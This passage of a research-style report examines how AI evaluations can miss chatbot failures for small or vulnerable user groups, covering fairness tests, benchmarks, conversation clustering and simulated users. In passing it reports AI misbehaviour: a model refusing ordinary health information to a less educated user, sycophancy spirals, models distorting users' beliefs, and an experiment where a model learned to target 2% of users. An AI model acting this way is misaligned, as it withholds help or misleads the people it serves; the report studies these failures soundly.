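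Published safety scores are far from that level. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 scores 0.994 out of 1 for self-harm on tests that include images. If this means the model fails 0.6% of the time, it could still fail 60% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users. These tests use requests for forbidden content, so the model should fail less often in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes its standard test of such requests as "relatively saturated", because recent models score almost perfectly. Scores can therefore stop improving long before they guarantee anything about a small group.

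The limit also depends on the group's share of the test, which may be smaller than its share of users. If a group makes up 1% of users but 0.1% of the test, an average failure rate of 0.1% allows a failure rate of up to 100% within the group, instead of 10%. If the test leaves the group out, the average sets no limit. The August version of GPT-5 scored between 0.982 and 1.000 on the six image tests, which did not reflect its 27% compliance on the hard test cases about psychosis and mania.

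### Changing only the user's name

Developers can also measure differences between groups directly. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. They placed a name in ChatGPT's memory or in the user's standing instructions, sent a request, and then repeated it with a different name. They had GPT-4o compare the two answers, without telling it which name had produced which, and judge whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype.

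OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of a random sample of chats, after allowing for differences that would arise by chance. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups. Older models had stereotype rates of up to about 1% in some areas, and requests to write a story produced stereotypes most often. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the results for race are less certain.

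This is strong evidence that a name alone rarely leads to a harmful stereotype. But men and women each make up a large share of users, and an average is already informative about groups of that size. ChatGPT can't learn from a name that someone has dyslexia or is in crisis. The test also kept the request identical, so it could not detect problems caused by how people write or what they ask about.

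The result for names seems to hold for a newer model. Tonneau and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.2, found that Black and White names changed the models' advice in almost exactly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99 across requests. The larger racial differences came from dialect and explicit statements of the user's race.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested traits that a name doesn't reveal. The test used 100 everyday questions, each with certain facts or warnings that a good answer must include. Cahyono added one line to the assistant's memory, saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. Two LLM judges then checked whether the answers of five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, left out anything critical.

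Cahyono had predicted that such a line would make two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, omit critical information at least 10 percentage points more often. The largest increase was only 8 points, for Gemini with second-language speakers, and only 3 of the 20 combinations of model and trait showed a clear increase. Gemini's 8-point increase may have little to do with the user's English, since three irrelevant lines of memory raised its omissions by 12 points.

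With only 100 answers per combination, the test could easily have missed a gap of a few points. A group can also get worse answers indirectly. A stored preference for "short, simple answers" raised Gemini's omissions from 16% to 64%. If people with limited English ask for simple answers more often, they will miss more warnings even though the model isn't reacting to their English.

### Do better models help the worst-served group?

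If the worst-served group benefited whenever the average improved, developers could mostly rely on the average to track progress. Older research on image and text classifiers gives some evidence that the two improve together. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models did as well as smaller ones for the worst group, and sometimes better. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites evidence that worst-group accuracy rises linearly with average accuracy.

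In other studies, the average gives a less fair picture. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that the accuracy gap between a majority and a minority grows when group membership is strongly but misleadingly linked to the right answer. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) cites a study of census data in which more training data improved overall accuracy while the differences between groups sometimes widened.

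The clearest recent evidence on language models comes from multilingual tests. *Global PIQA* (2025) measures common-sense reasoning in more than 100 languages. The table shows four models' accuracy in their best and worst languages.

| | Best language | Worst language | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 92% | 20% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 95% | 18% | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 28% | 71 |
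| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 32% | 68 |

The full GPT-5.4 scored 7 points higher than Nano in its best language and 8 points higher in its worst, so the gap between best and worst hardly changed. The gain in the worst language was far too small to make the model useful to people who speak it. The worst language for every model in the table except Nano was Ekpeye, which is spoken in Nigeria.

Changing models may not help these users much either. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models did worst in largely the same languages. Average scores rose from 42% for the languages with the fewest digital resources to 70% for those with the most.

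A smaller gap is not always better, because a model that is equally bad in every language has no gap. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that two older models performed more evenly across languages than GPT-4 but worse overall. Evaluators need a group's failure rate as well as its distance from the average to know whether the group is better off.

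In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared standard US or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest systems.

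Some new systems were also much worse for particular accents. On one set of English recordings, Meta's MMS had a word error rate 65 percentage points higher for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, than the OpenAI system before it in the comparison. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, not to improve English, so this doesn't show that progress in English recognition hurts people with minority accents. But none of the datasets in Meta's own evaluation focused on accents, so such a decline in accuracy was easy to miss.

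Models with similar average scores can also differ in how evenly they treat people. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 models that rate the work of call-centre staff. It measured how often a model's judgement flipped when only details about identity changed. Larger models were generally more consistent. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were within 2 points of each other in accuracy, but GPT-5 mini flipped 6.3% of its judgements and GPT-4o mini flipped 10.9%.

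### Why published gaps may be too large

Researchers who compare many groups will find some gaps by chance. If a model treats 20 groups identically and a researcher runs an independent test on each at the usual 5% significance threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statistical corrections can deal with this, but readers can't apply them if a paper reports only the groups that showed a gap. Cahyono's paper avoids the problem by reporting a prediction that failed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues likewise reported that a user's country alone made essentially no difference to the scores of GPT-4 and Llama, although it did affect Claude's.

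Picking out the worst group exaggerates its failure rate, even if the researcher reports every group. If ten groups each have 100 test conversations and a true failure rate of 5%, chance alone will give the group with the most failures a measured rate of about 8.6% on average, and the group with the fewest about 2%. The model would seem to fail one group about four times as often as another, although their true rates are equal.

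The worst-performing group often changes when a test is repeated. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares four groups over repeated evaluations. Under one of the methods tested, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups were equally likely to come last. Results vary even more when samples are small. In one hospital in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, the worst group's accuracy fell from 75% to 50% after researchers added training data, probably because the samples were small. In a group of four patients, one extra error would cause that drop.

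The way researchers describe users can also inflate a gap. Weeber and colleagues warn that this can happen when a profile states a trait outright. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, adds that without matched prompts and control over the model's randomness, researchers can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the wording.

### Why finding no difference can also mislead

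A name can only reveal unequal treatment if the model associates it with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues used names common among Black Americans, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. Suppose a model gave bad advice 10 percentage points more often to users it identified as Black, but identified only 20% of Black users from their names. If it treated the other 80% like everyone else, a test based on names would find a gap of 2 points.

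GPT-5.2's salary advice followed a similar pattern. It suggested about $1,200 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was White. The difference between the races that the researchers had signalled was only about $240, which could be due to chance.

Some groups have no typical names, so an evaluator who relies on names can miss differences in their results. Weeber and colleagues found no significant differences when they used gender-neutral names to represent non-binary people. When they signalled gender in other ways, mostly by stating it, the results for non-binary users differed from those for men or women in six of eight tasks.

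Stating the trait does not always solve the problem. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) notes that a direct mention of race can trigger safeguards that hide how a model would otherwise behave. A model might then pass the test and still treat people differently when they reveal their background only through their writing. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that, in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, a test using only one kind of signal would contradict the majority of signals about which group was better off. They recommend testing several signals and reporting each one separately.

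Real conversations don't contain artificial signals, but they come only from people who still use the product. Suppose 1,000 people from one group try a chatbot. It fails half of them in 40% of their conversations and the other half in 2%, so the group's failure rate is 21%. If 400 of the people with the higher failure rate stop using it and everyone else stays, the rate among the remaining 600 falls to about 8%, although the model hasn't changed. The average for all users also falls.

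Eloundou and colleagues drew their private chats from English-language requests by ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who had found the product good enough to pay for. Someone who left after a few useless answers would not be in the sample. This matters less for comparing how ChatGPT answers the same request under different names than it would for estimating how often ChatGPT fails people. To count the people who left, a developer would have to follow new users from their first conversation and ask those who stop why they did.

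## How do evaluators find the groups in which a model fails?

Most methods work only if evaluators already suspect that the model fails a particular group. Evaluators can split test results by group, change the user profile and see whether the answer changes, or ask members of the group to help design the test. Two other methods search for failures without requiring evaluators to name a group first, but they depend on the affected conversations resembling each other. One of these two found only 36% of the failures that researchers had set up to test it.

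| Method | What evaluators need | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Split results by group | A list of groups and a label for each test conversation | Groups that are not on the list, and combinations of traits |
| Change only the user profile | A guess about which traits matter | Problems caused by how people write or what they ask about |
| Design the test with members of the group | Access to the group | Harms that members do not notice |
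| Search for clusters of errors | Many answers already marked as right or wrong | Groups whose conversations have little in common |
| Cluster real conversations | Access to a developer's data | Groups too small to pass privacy rules |

### Splitting results by group

Evaluators can easily measure results separately for each group once they know which group each test conversation belongs to. Most safety prompts don't contain that information, so a developer who wants a result for one group usually has to build a separate test for that group.

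OpenAI published its first such results for teenagers in August 2026, in the system card *GPT-5.6* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a developer releases with a new model. The test uses difficult examples from real conversations and scores how well the model follows stricter rules for users under 18, with 1 as a perfect score.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
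| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |

The June model averaged 0.84 across the six topics, which would have hidden its poor result on eating disorders. Evaluators testing a model on one group therefore also need to break down the results by topic.

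OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the versions, even though the eating disorder score rose by 17 points. An ordinary significance test would detect a rise that large with about 50 conversations per model, so OpenAI probably used fewer conversations or a stricter threshold.

These scores can't show whether ChatGPT treats teenagers worse than adults, because the tests for adults use different prompts and rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the newer model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six topics, but OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for under-18s switched on. In real use, those protections apply only if ChatGPT knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so the scores don't show how it treats a 15-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult.

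The August card also reports results for simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, significantly below the 0.967 of the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried the model with real users, and planned to investigate why. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. A score of 0.9 could therefore mean that one message in every ten-message conversation breaks the policies, or that every message does in one conversation out of ten.

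The August card has no section on results by language, or on results for disabled or older users. OpenAI reports results by age only for teenagers, and by a user's state of mind only for these three kinds of conversation.

### Why single traits are not enough

Splitting results by one trait at a time can hide how badly a model performs for a group defined by two traits, such as the darker-skinned women in the face-labelling tests.

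In the extreme case, results for single traits show no problem at all. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a system that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
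| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system could reject every Black woman even though an evaluator who compared men with women, and then Black people with white people, would find no difference. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme disparities when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making systems fairer often equalised results for single traits but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

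The number of groups grows quickly with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as being over 75 or having dyslexia, define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. If evaluators also include groups defined by only some of the traits, such as everyone over 75 with dyslexia, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups. A computer can check that many almost instantly, so the main obstacle is a lack of data. A test with 10,000 conversations would have about ten per group if they were spread evenly, and far fewer for rare combinations. Even if the model treated every group identically, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 51 false alarms.

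With 40 traits there are more than a trillion groups, so computing time becomes a problem too. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning, finding a rule that predicts better than chance even if no rule predicts perfectly. For example, if the model often fails people who are over 75, have a low income and speak English as a second language, those three traits form a simple rule that predicts failures. Theorists have shown that finding such rules is computationally hard in the worst case, even when the rules are simple and combine only a few traits, so evaluators shouldn't expect a fast method that always succeeds.

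The same equivalence is useful in practice because ordinary prediction methods often work well on real data, even without a guarantee. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a crime dataset with 18 protected traits. An evaluator could similarly train a small model to predict a chatbot's failures from users' traits and see which combinations of traits predict failure.

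The evaluator would then need to test those groups on new conversations. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect system looks unfair to a group defined afterwards as exactly the people it got wrong. A search that allows sufficiently complicated groups will always find such a group.

Their measure of fairness also gives small groups little protection. It multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and everyone's, and requires the result to stay below a limit:

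group's share × gap in acceptance rate ≤ limit

If a test multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population and sets a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population passes however badly the system treats it, because the gap can't exceed 1. The average failure rate has the same weakness. Checking every combination of attributes helps a small group only if the evaluator also looks at the failure rate within that group.

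### Changing only the user profile

Evaluators can also send a model the same request several times and change only the user profile. In many comparisons between groups, differences in the model's answers may arise because different people ask different questions, and matched prompts remove this problem. The wording of the profile can still affect the result, so careful evaluators describe each trait in several ways.

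Evaluators also have to decide whether the answer should depend on the user. When Claude refused to tell a less educated user about ovulation, it changed its answer for no good reason. The opposite failure is to give everyone the same answer when it is dangerous for some of them. For example, someone who asks how long a person can go without eating may be curious, but a factual answer could harm a person with anorexia.

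*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents U-SafeBench, a benchmark for this second failure. It has 157 user profiles, which describe medical conditions or criminal records. In 1,507 test cases, the request is harmless from most people but risky from the user in the profile, as when a pregnant woman orders alcohol. Another 429 cases pair requests of this kind with a harmless profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. A model's safety score is the share of risky cases it refuses, and its helpfulness score is the share of harmless cases in which it complies.

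The 18 models had an average safety score of 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 63.8%, and GPT-4o scored 31.9%. In and colleagues cite a score of 99.18% for GPT-4 on a conventional safety benchmark. Three models built specifically to detect harmful content scored below 6%. Models refused 43.1% of the risky questions but only 9.9% of the risky requests to act for the user, which were mostly product orders. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

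A model that refused every request would score 100% on safety, so the safety score alone doesn't show whether a model's refusals depended on the user's profile. On average, the models refused 18.4% of requests from users with harmless profiles (a helpfulness score of 81.6%), almost the same as the 18.6% for users at risk. The comparison is rough because the smaller set may contain a different mix of requests, but it suggests that the profile had little effect on most models' refusals.

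| | Refused, risky profile | Refused, harmless profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.2% | 31.2% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Claude clearly reacted, although about half of its refusals in the risky cases may reflect general caution. Gemma refused healthy users more often than users at risk.

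In and colleagues also tried a two-step prompt in which the model first listed what it should avoid doing for this user, then answered with that list in context. Claude's safety score rose to 83.5%, and the model refused fewer harmless requests. By the Codex paper's definition, some of Claude's original failures therefore look like misalignment rather than a lack of skill. The average safety score of the 15 general-purpose models rose much less, from 21.3% to 28.0%.

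U-SafeBench treats refusal as the only safe response, which is too simple. A good answer to someone with anorexia might be to ask how they are and suggest someone to talk to. A person with a conviction for arson may just want to light a campfire. Refusing to sell cocktail ingredients to everyone with depression would be patronising. Training a model to score well on this benchmark could make it withhold ordinary help from people because of their medical history.

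### Changing what the judge knows

Evaluators can keep the model's answer fixed and change what the judge knows about the user. Using this method, Kempermann and colleagues found that a judge could rate the same advice as safe for a generic user but somewhat unsafe for a vulnerable one.

The evaluators started with Reddit posts asking for advice about health or money. They used these posts to prepare 48 questions that anyone might ask, on eight themes such as managing debt and buying a home. They then put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

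People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the user profiles. For each theme, the researchers chose three profiles of users with low vulnerability, three with medium and three with high. Highly vulnerable users had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate warnings.

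| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 | about 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium vulnerability | about 4 | about 5 |
| High vulnerability | about 3 | about 3 |

The score for a generic user was accurate or slightly too low for people with few problems, but about two points too high for the most vulnerable people. All three models showed a similar pattern.

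Kempermann and colleagues' second study added one, three or five personal facts to each question. For this study, they asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which facts they would be most likely to mention, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. People seem willing to mention most of what an adviser would need, although they may share less in practice than they say.

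With these facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about one point lower than the score from a judge who had not seen the profile. Choosing the facts by relevance instead of likelihood made no significant difference, as expected, since the lists were so similar. The gap may remain because the models used the facts poorly or because five facts were not enough. Models in U-SafeBench also failed at-risk users when the prompt stated the relevant condition, so missing information does not fully explain the failures.

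The main weakness is that the judge was not validated. Kempermann and colleagues refined its instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, and they see the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that it was reliable. However, the same judge scored everything, so any bias would also have been consistent. It might mark down any advice after reading about a person in difficulty. Researchers could test this by showing it profiles in which the user's problems have nothing to do with the question. If the scores still fell, part of the two-point drop would come from the judge.

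### Designing the test with members of the group

Evaluators may know which group they are worried about but not how the model fails that group. The disabled people who helped to design DisaBench chose its categories of harm, and they could recognise dangers that most testers would overlook, such as advice that a blind cook should touch a hot pan.

Workshops take time and money, and the results depend on who takes part. Someone who can join an online workshop may have different problems from someone who can't use a computer without help. Holding workshops for hundreds of combinations of traits would also be impractical, so they suit groups that evaluators already have a reason to examine closely.

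Members of a group can only report harms they notice. Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated their conversations higher than average, so they would be unlikely to complain about those conversations in a workshop. People in a severe crisis can't easily take part, and evaluators usually ask clinicians instead.

In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, professionals with experience advising clients invented the vulnerable users. These professionals may know little about people who never see an adviser, even though those people may be especially likely to ask a chatbot.

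### Searching for clusters of errors

A slice is a set of test examples that share some characteristic. Slice discovery aims to find slices in which a model makes unusually many errors, without needing a list of groups beforehand. One example is X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, which evaluators could not pick out by label because hospitals had not labelled their X-rays by whether a drain was visible.

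*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method. Suppose a program that checks photographs for birds wrongly reports them in many pictures of empty sky.

Domino first turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Similar photographs get similar numbers. The embedding model also learned from captions, so the phrase "blue sky" gets numbers close to those for photographs of the sky.

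In the second step, Domino sorts the photographs into slices. It looks for photographs that have similar content and also have the same correct label and the same prediction from the program. It does this by choosing the slices that make the following sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice *j*) × P(content *i* | *j*) × P(label *i* | *j*)^γ × P(prediction *i* | *j*)^γ

Here *i* runs over the photographs and *j* over the slices, and γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the content. If γ is very low, Domino groups similar pictures whether or not the program classified them correctly. If it is very high, Domino groups all the false alarms together even if the pictures have nothing in common. A suitable value in between should produce a slice of empty skies in which the program wrongly reported a bird.

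In the third step, Domino describes the slice in words. It averages the embeddings of the photographs in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common label, which leaves what is distinctive about these photographs. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to the result. For the bird program, the closest phrase might be "sky".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each problem had a known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday photographs, its first choice of description was right for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on why the model had failed. When the failures came from a misleading correlation, a much simpler method that only sorted examples by label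 and prediction did better than Domino.

Domino missed almost two-thirds of the slices, even though each problem was known to contain one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. They also ask whether it might be less likely to find underrepresented groups, because its embeddings come from web images and text. The rare slices in the test still made up 1% to 10% of their category, so the test provides little evidence about whether Domino can find a group of one in a thousand.

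Domino is several years old, and newer embeddings may improve on these results. But a search through chatbot conversations would face two further problems. First, Domino needs labels showing which answers are wrong, and whether advice was harmful is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird. If an evaluator labeled the errors with automated classifiers like those that missed nearly all the harmful responses in DisaBench, the search would have almost no labeled errors to work with.

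The other problem is that embeddings of conversations mostly reflect their subject. People in a mental health crisis may talk about similar things, so their conversations could form a cluster, but people with dyslexia ask about recipes, tax and football like everyone else. A search could spread their conversations over hundreds of clusters and find nothing unusual in any of them, even if the model regularly gave these users worse answers.

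### Clustering real conversations

The methods described so far use test examples, which may not represent the people a model fails. Developers also have millions of real conversations, but these contain private information, and nobody could read enough of them by hand.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns in user conversations without having staff read them. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. Another model gives each group a title and a short description, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy from broad subjects to specific tasks. Before analysts see the results, Clio removes groups that are too small and descriptions that still contain private information.

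In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio shows what people talk about. To find where Claude fails, analysts need to add another measurement, such as the share of conversations in each cluster that Claude refused. To check its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations, Anthropic had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was and looked for clusters where the ratings didn't match the classifiers' results. The classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or a job application, possibly because these documents contain so many personal details. An evaluator who had listed groups by age, language and disability might never have thought to check job applicants.

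Clio can miss small groups because, to protect privacy, it discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. With that minimum, a situation that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000 and be left out of the results. In a sample of a million it would appear about 100 times, but analysts would see it only if Clio put at least half of those conversations in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can group rare topics badly and is not useful for identifying rare behaviour.

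A lower minimum group size would reveal smaller groups but make their members easier to identify. Annamalai and colleagues show that systems of this kind can already leak private information. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum and allows a few authorised employees to trace results back to accounts. It uses these investigations to find people who misuse Claude, but the same access could help it find small groups that Claude serves badly.

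Evaluators can also decide in advance what to look for, as researchers did when they had Claude rate 1.5 million conversations for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or decisions. This can find a failure spread across many topics, but evaluators have to think of the failure first.

Outside researchers have begun to use Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages.

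The results were sensitive to the wording of the researchers' questions, and a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there failed on Claude's data because people use Claude for different things. Misclassification would be a particular problem in studying a small group. If 0.1% of users were in crisis and a question wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, more than nine in ten of the users it flagged would not be in crisis.

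## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Evaluators can use simulated users to rank models roughly, but simulations can give a badly wrong estimate of how well a model serves a particular group. In a 2026 study of an online shopping assistant, tests with simulated customers estimated the assistant's success rate almost correctly for white speakers of Standard American English but overestimated it by about 11 percentage points for Black speakers of African American English.

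Evaluators use simulated users because they are cheap and fast and can have similar conversations with each new model. Simulation also avoids putting vulnerable people at risk. *PatientHub* (2026), which describes software for simulating patients, warns that testing a mental health chatbot on real users could expose them to harmful advice. The audits of how chatbots respond to people in crisis used simulated users for the same reason, as did the experiment in which a model learned to target 2% of its users.

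For a result to carry over to real people, the simulated users have to trigger a failure about as often as real members of the group would. An evaluator who only wants to compare two groups can accept some error, as long as it is the same for both:

measured gap = true gap + (error for group A − error for group B)

If a simulator makes a model look 5 points better with every group, the measured gap between groups is still correct. But a simulator that makes the model look 10 points better with only one group can hide a 10-point gap.

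### Real and simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a model works as a customer service agent. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes in the shop's database and gives the customer all the required information.

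A language model normally plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues replaced it with people from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each group, who completed four tasks each. GPT-4o was always the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play the customer too and ran each task five times. They picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five runs, so the success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was 50% by design.

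To measure how well the simulation predicted results with people, they used a calibration error:

calibration error = *w*₁|*h*₁ − *s*₁| + … + *w*₆|*h*₆ − *s*₆|

For each difficulty level, *h* is the success rate with people, *s* is the success rate with simulated customers, and *w* is the level's share of the conversations with people. An error of 15 means the simulated success rate was off by an average of 15 percentage points per level.

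| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
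| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated rate of 50% was about 17 points too high for the oldest speakers of African American English. The gap between the dialects remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant.

The simulation also had a sizeable calibration error for speakers of Standard American English, even though its average was almost right for them. US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this error is probably due to chance, because a task that fails five times in a row may well succeed on a later run. But chance would raise the calibration error for every group, so it is unlikely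 to explain why the error was so much larger for African American English.

The choice of simulator mattered almost as much as the dialect. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### How solid is the dialect gap?

The figure for the oldest speakers of African American English comes from only 22 people, so the true gap in that age group could be much smaller or larger than 19 points. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, everyone in one dialect group was white and everyone in the other was Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Participants reported the English they use every day, but some may have written to a customer service agent in more standard English.

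The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people playing the customer to see who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent caused 49% of the failures and the customer 40%. With people, the agent caused 24% and the customer 62%, for example by misunderstanding the task instructions or following only part of them. Some of the dialect gap could therefore come from how people handled the role-play. But real customers also leave things out, and a good agent should ask for the missing information.

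The study measured task success, not misconduct such as deception or sycophancy. The automatic check is also strict. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through τ-Bench tasks with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. Of the conversations that the check marked as failures, participants considered 71% successful. Seshadri and colleagues tested only GPT-4o as the agent, so the gap may differ with current models.

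### How simulated users behave

When GPT-4o played the customer, 39% of its messages were polite, compared with 20% of people's messages, and it asked questions roughly twice as often. Politeness does not explain the dialect gap, because the two groups of US participants were about equally polite.

Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulators and found that most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than real users did. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulators tended to give all their details at once and to stay friendly when something went wrong. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Simulated users are also too patient. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared them with customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer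 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers.

A test for sycophancy depends on how users react to agreement and disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated user with a delusion might do the same, which would put less pressure on the chatbot to agree than a real person would. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users, so evaluators have to check each simulator separately.

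*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models, then had GPT-4o play each of these people. When real users became more flattering and agreeable, the models tended to become more sycophantic in their next reply, and the reverse was also true. When simulated users became more flattering and agreeable, the models became less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a spiral in which a person and a chatbot encourage each other.

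The simulated users recovered the overall ranking of the four models. But they picked the favourite model of the person they were simulating only 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time.

### From imitation to caricature

The simulated customers in the main τ-Bench comparison had no dialect or nationality. A model can be told whom to play, but it may then produce a caricature. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) call a portrayal a caricature when the simulated person is recognisably different from a generic one and the model exaggerates the traits that set them apart. They found that GPT-4's portrayals of marginalised groups were especially prone to this.

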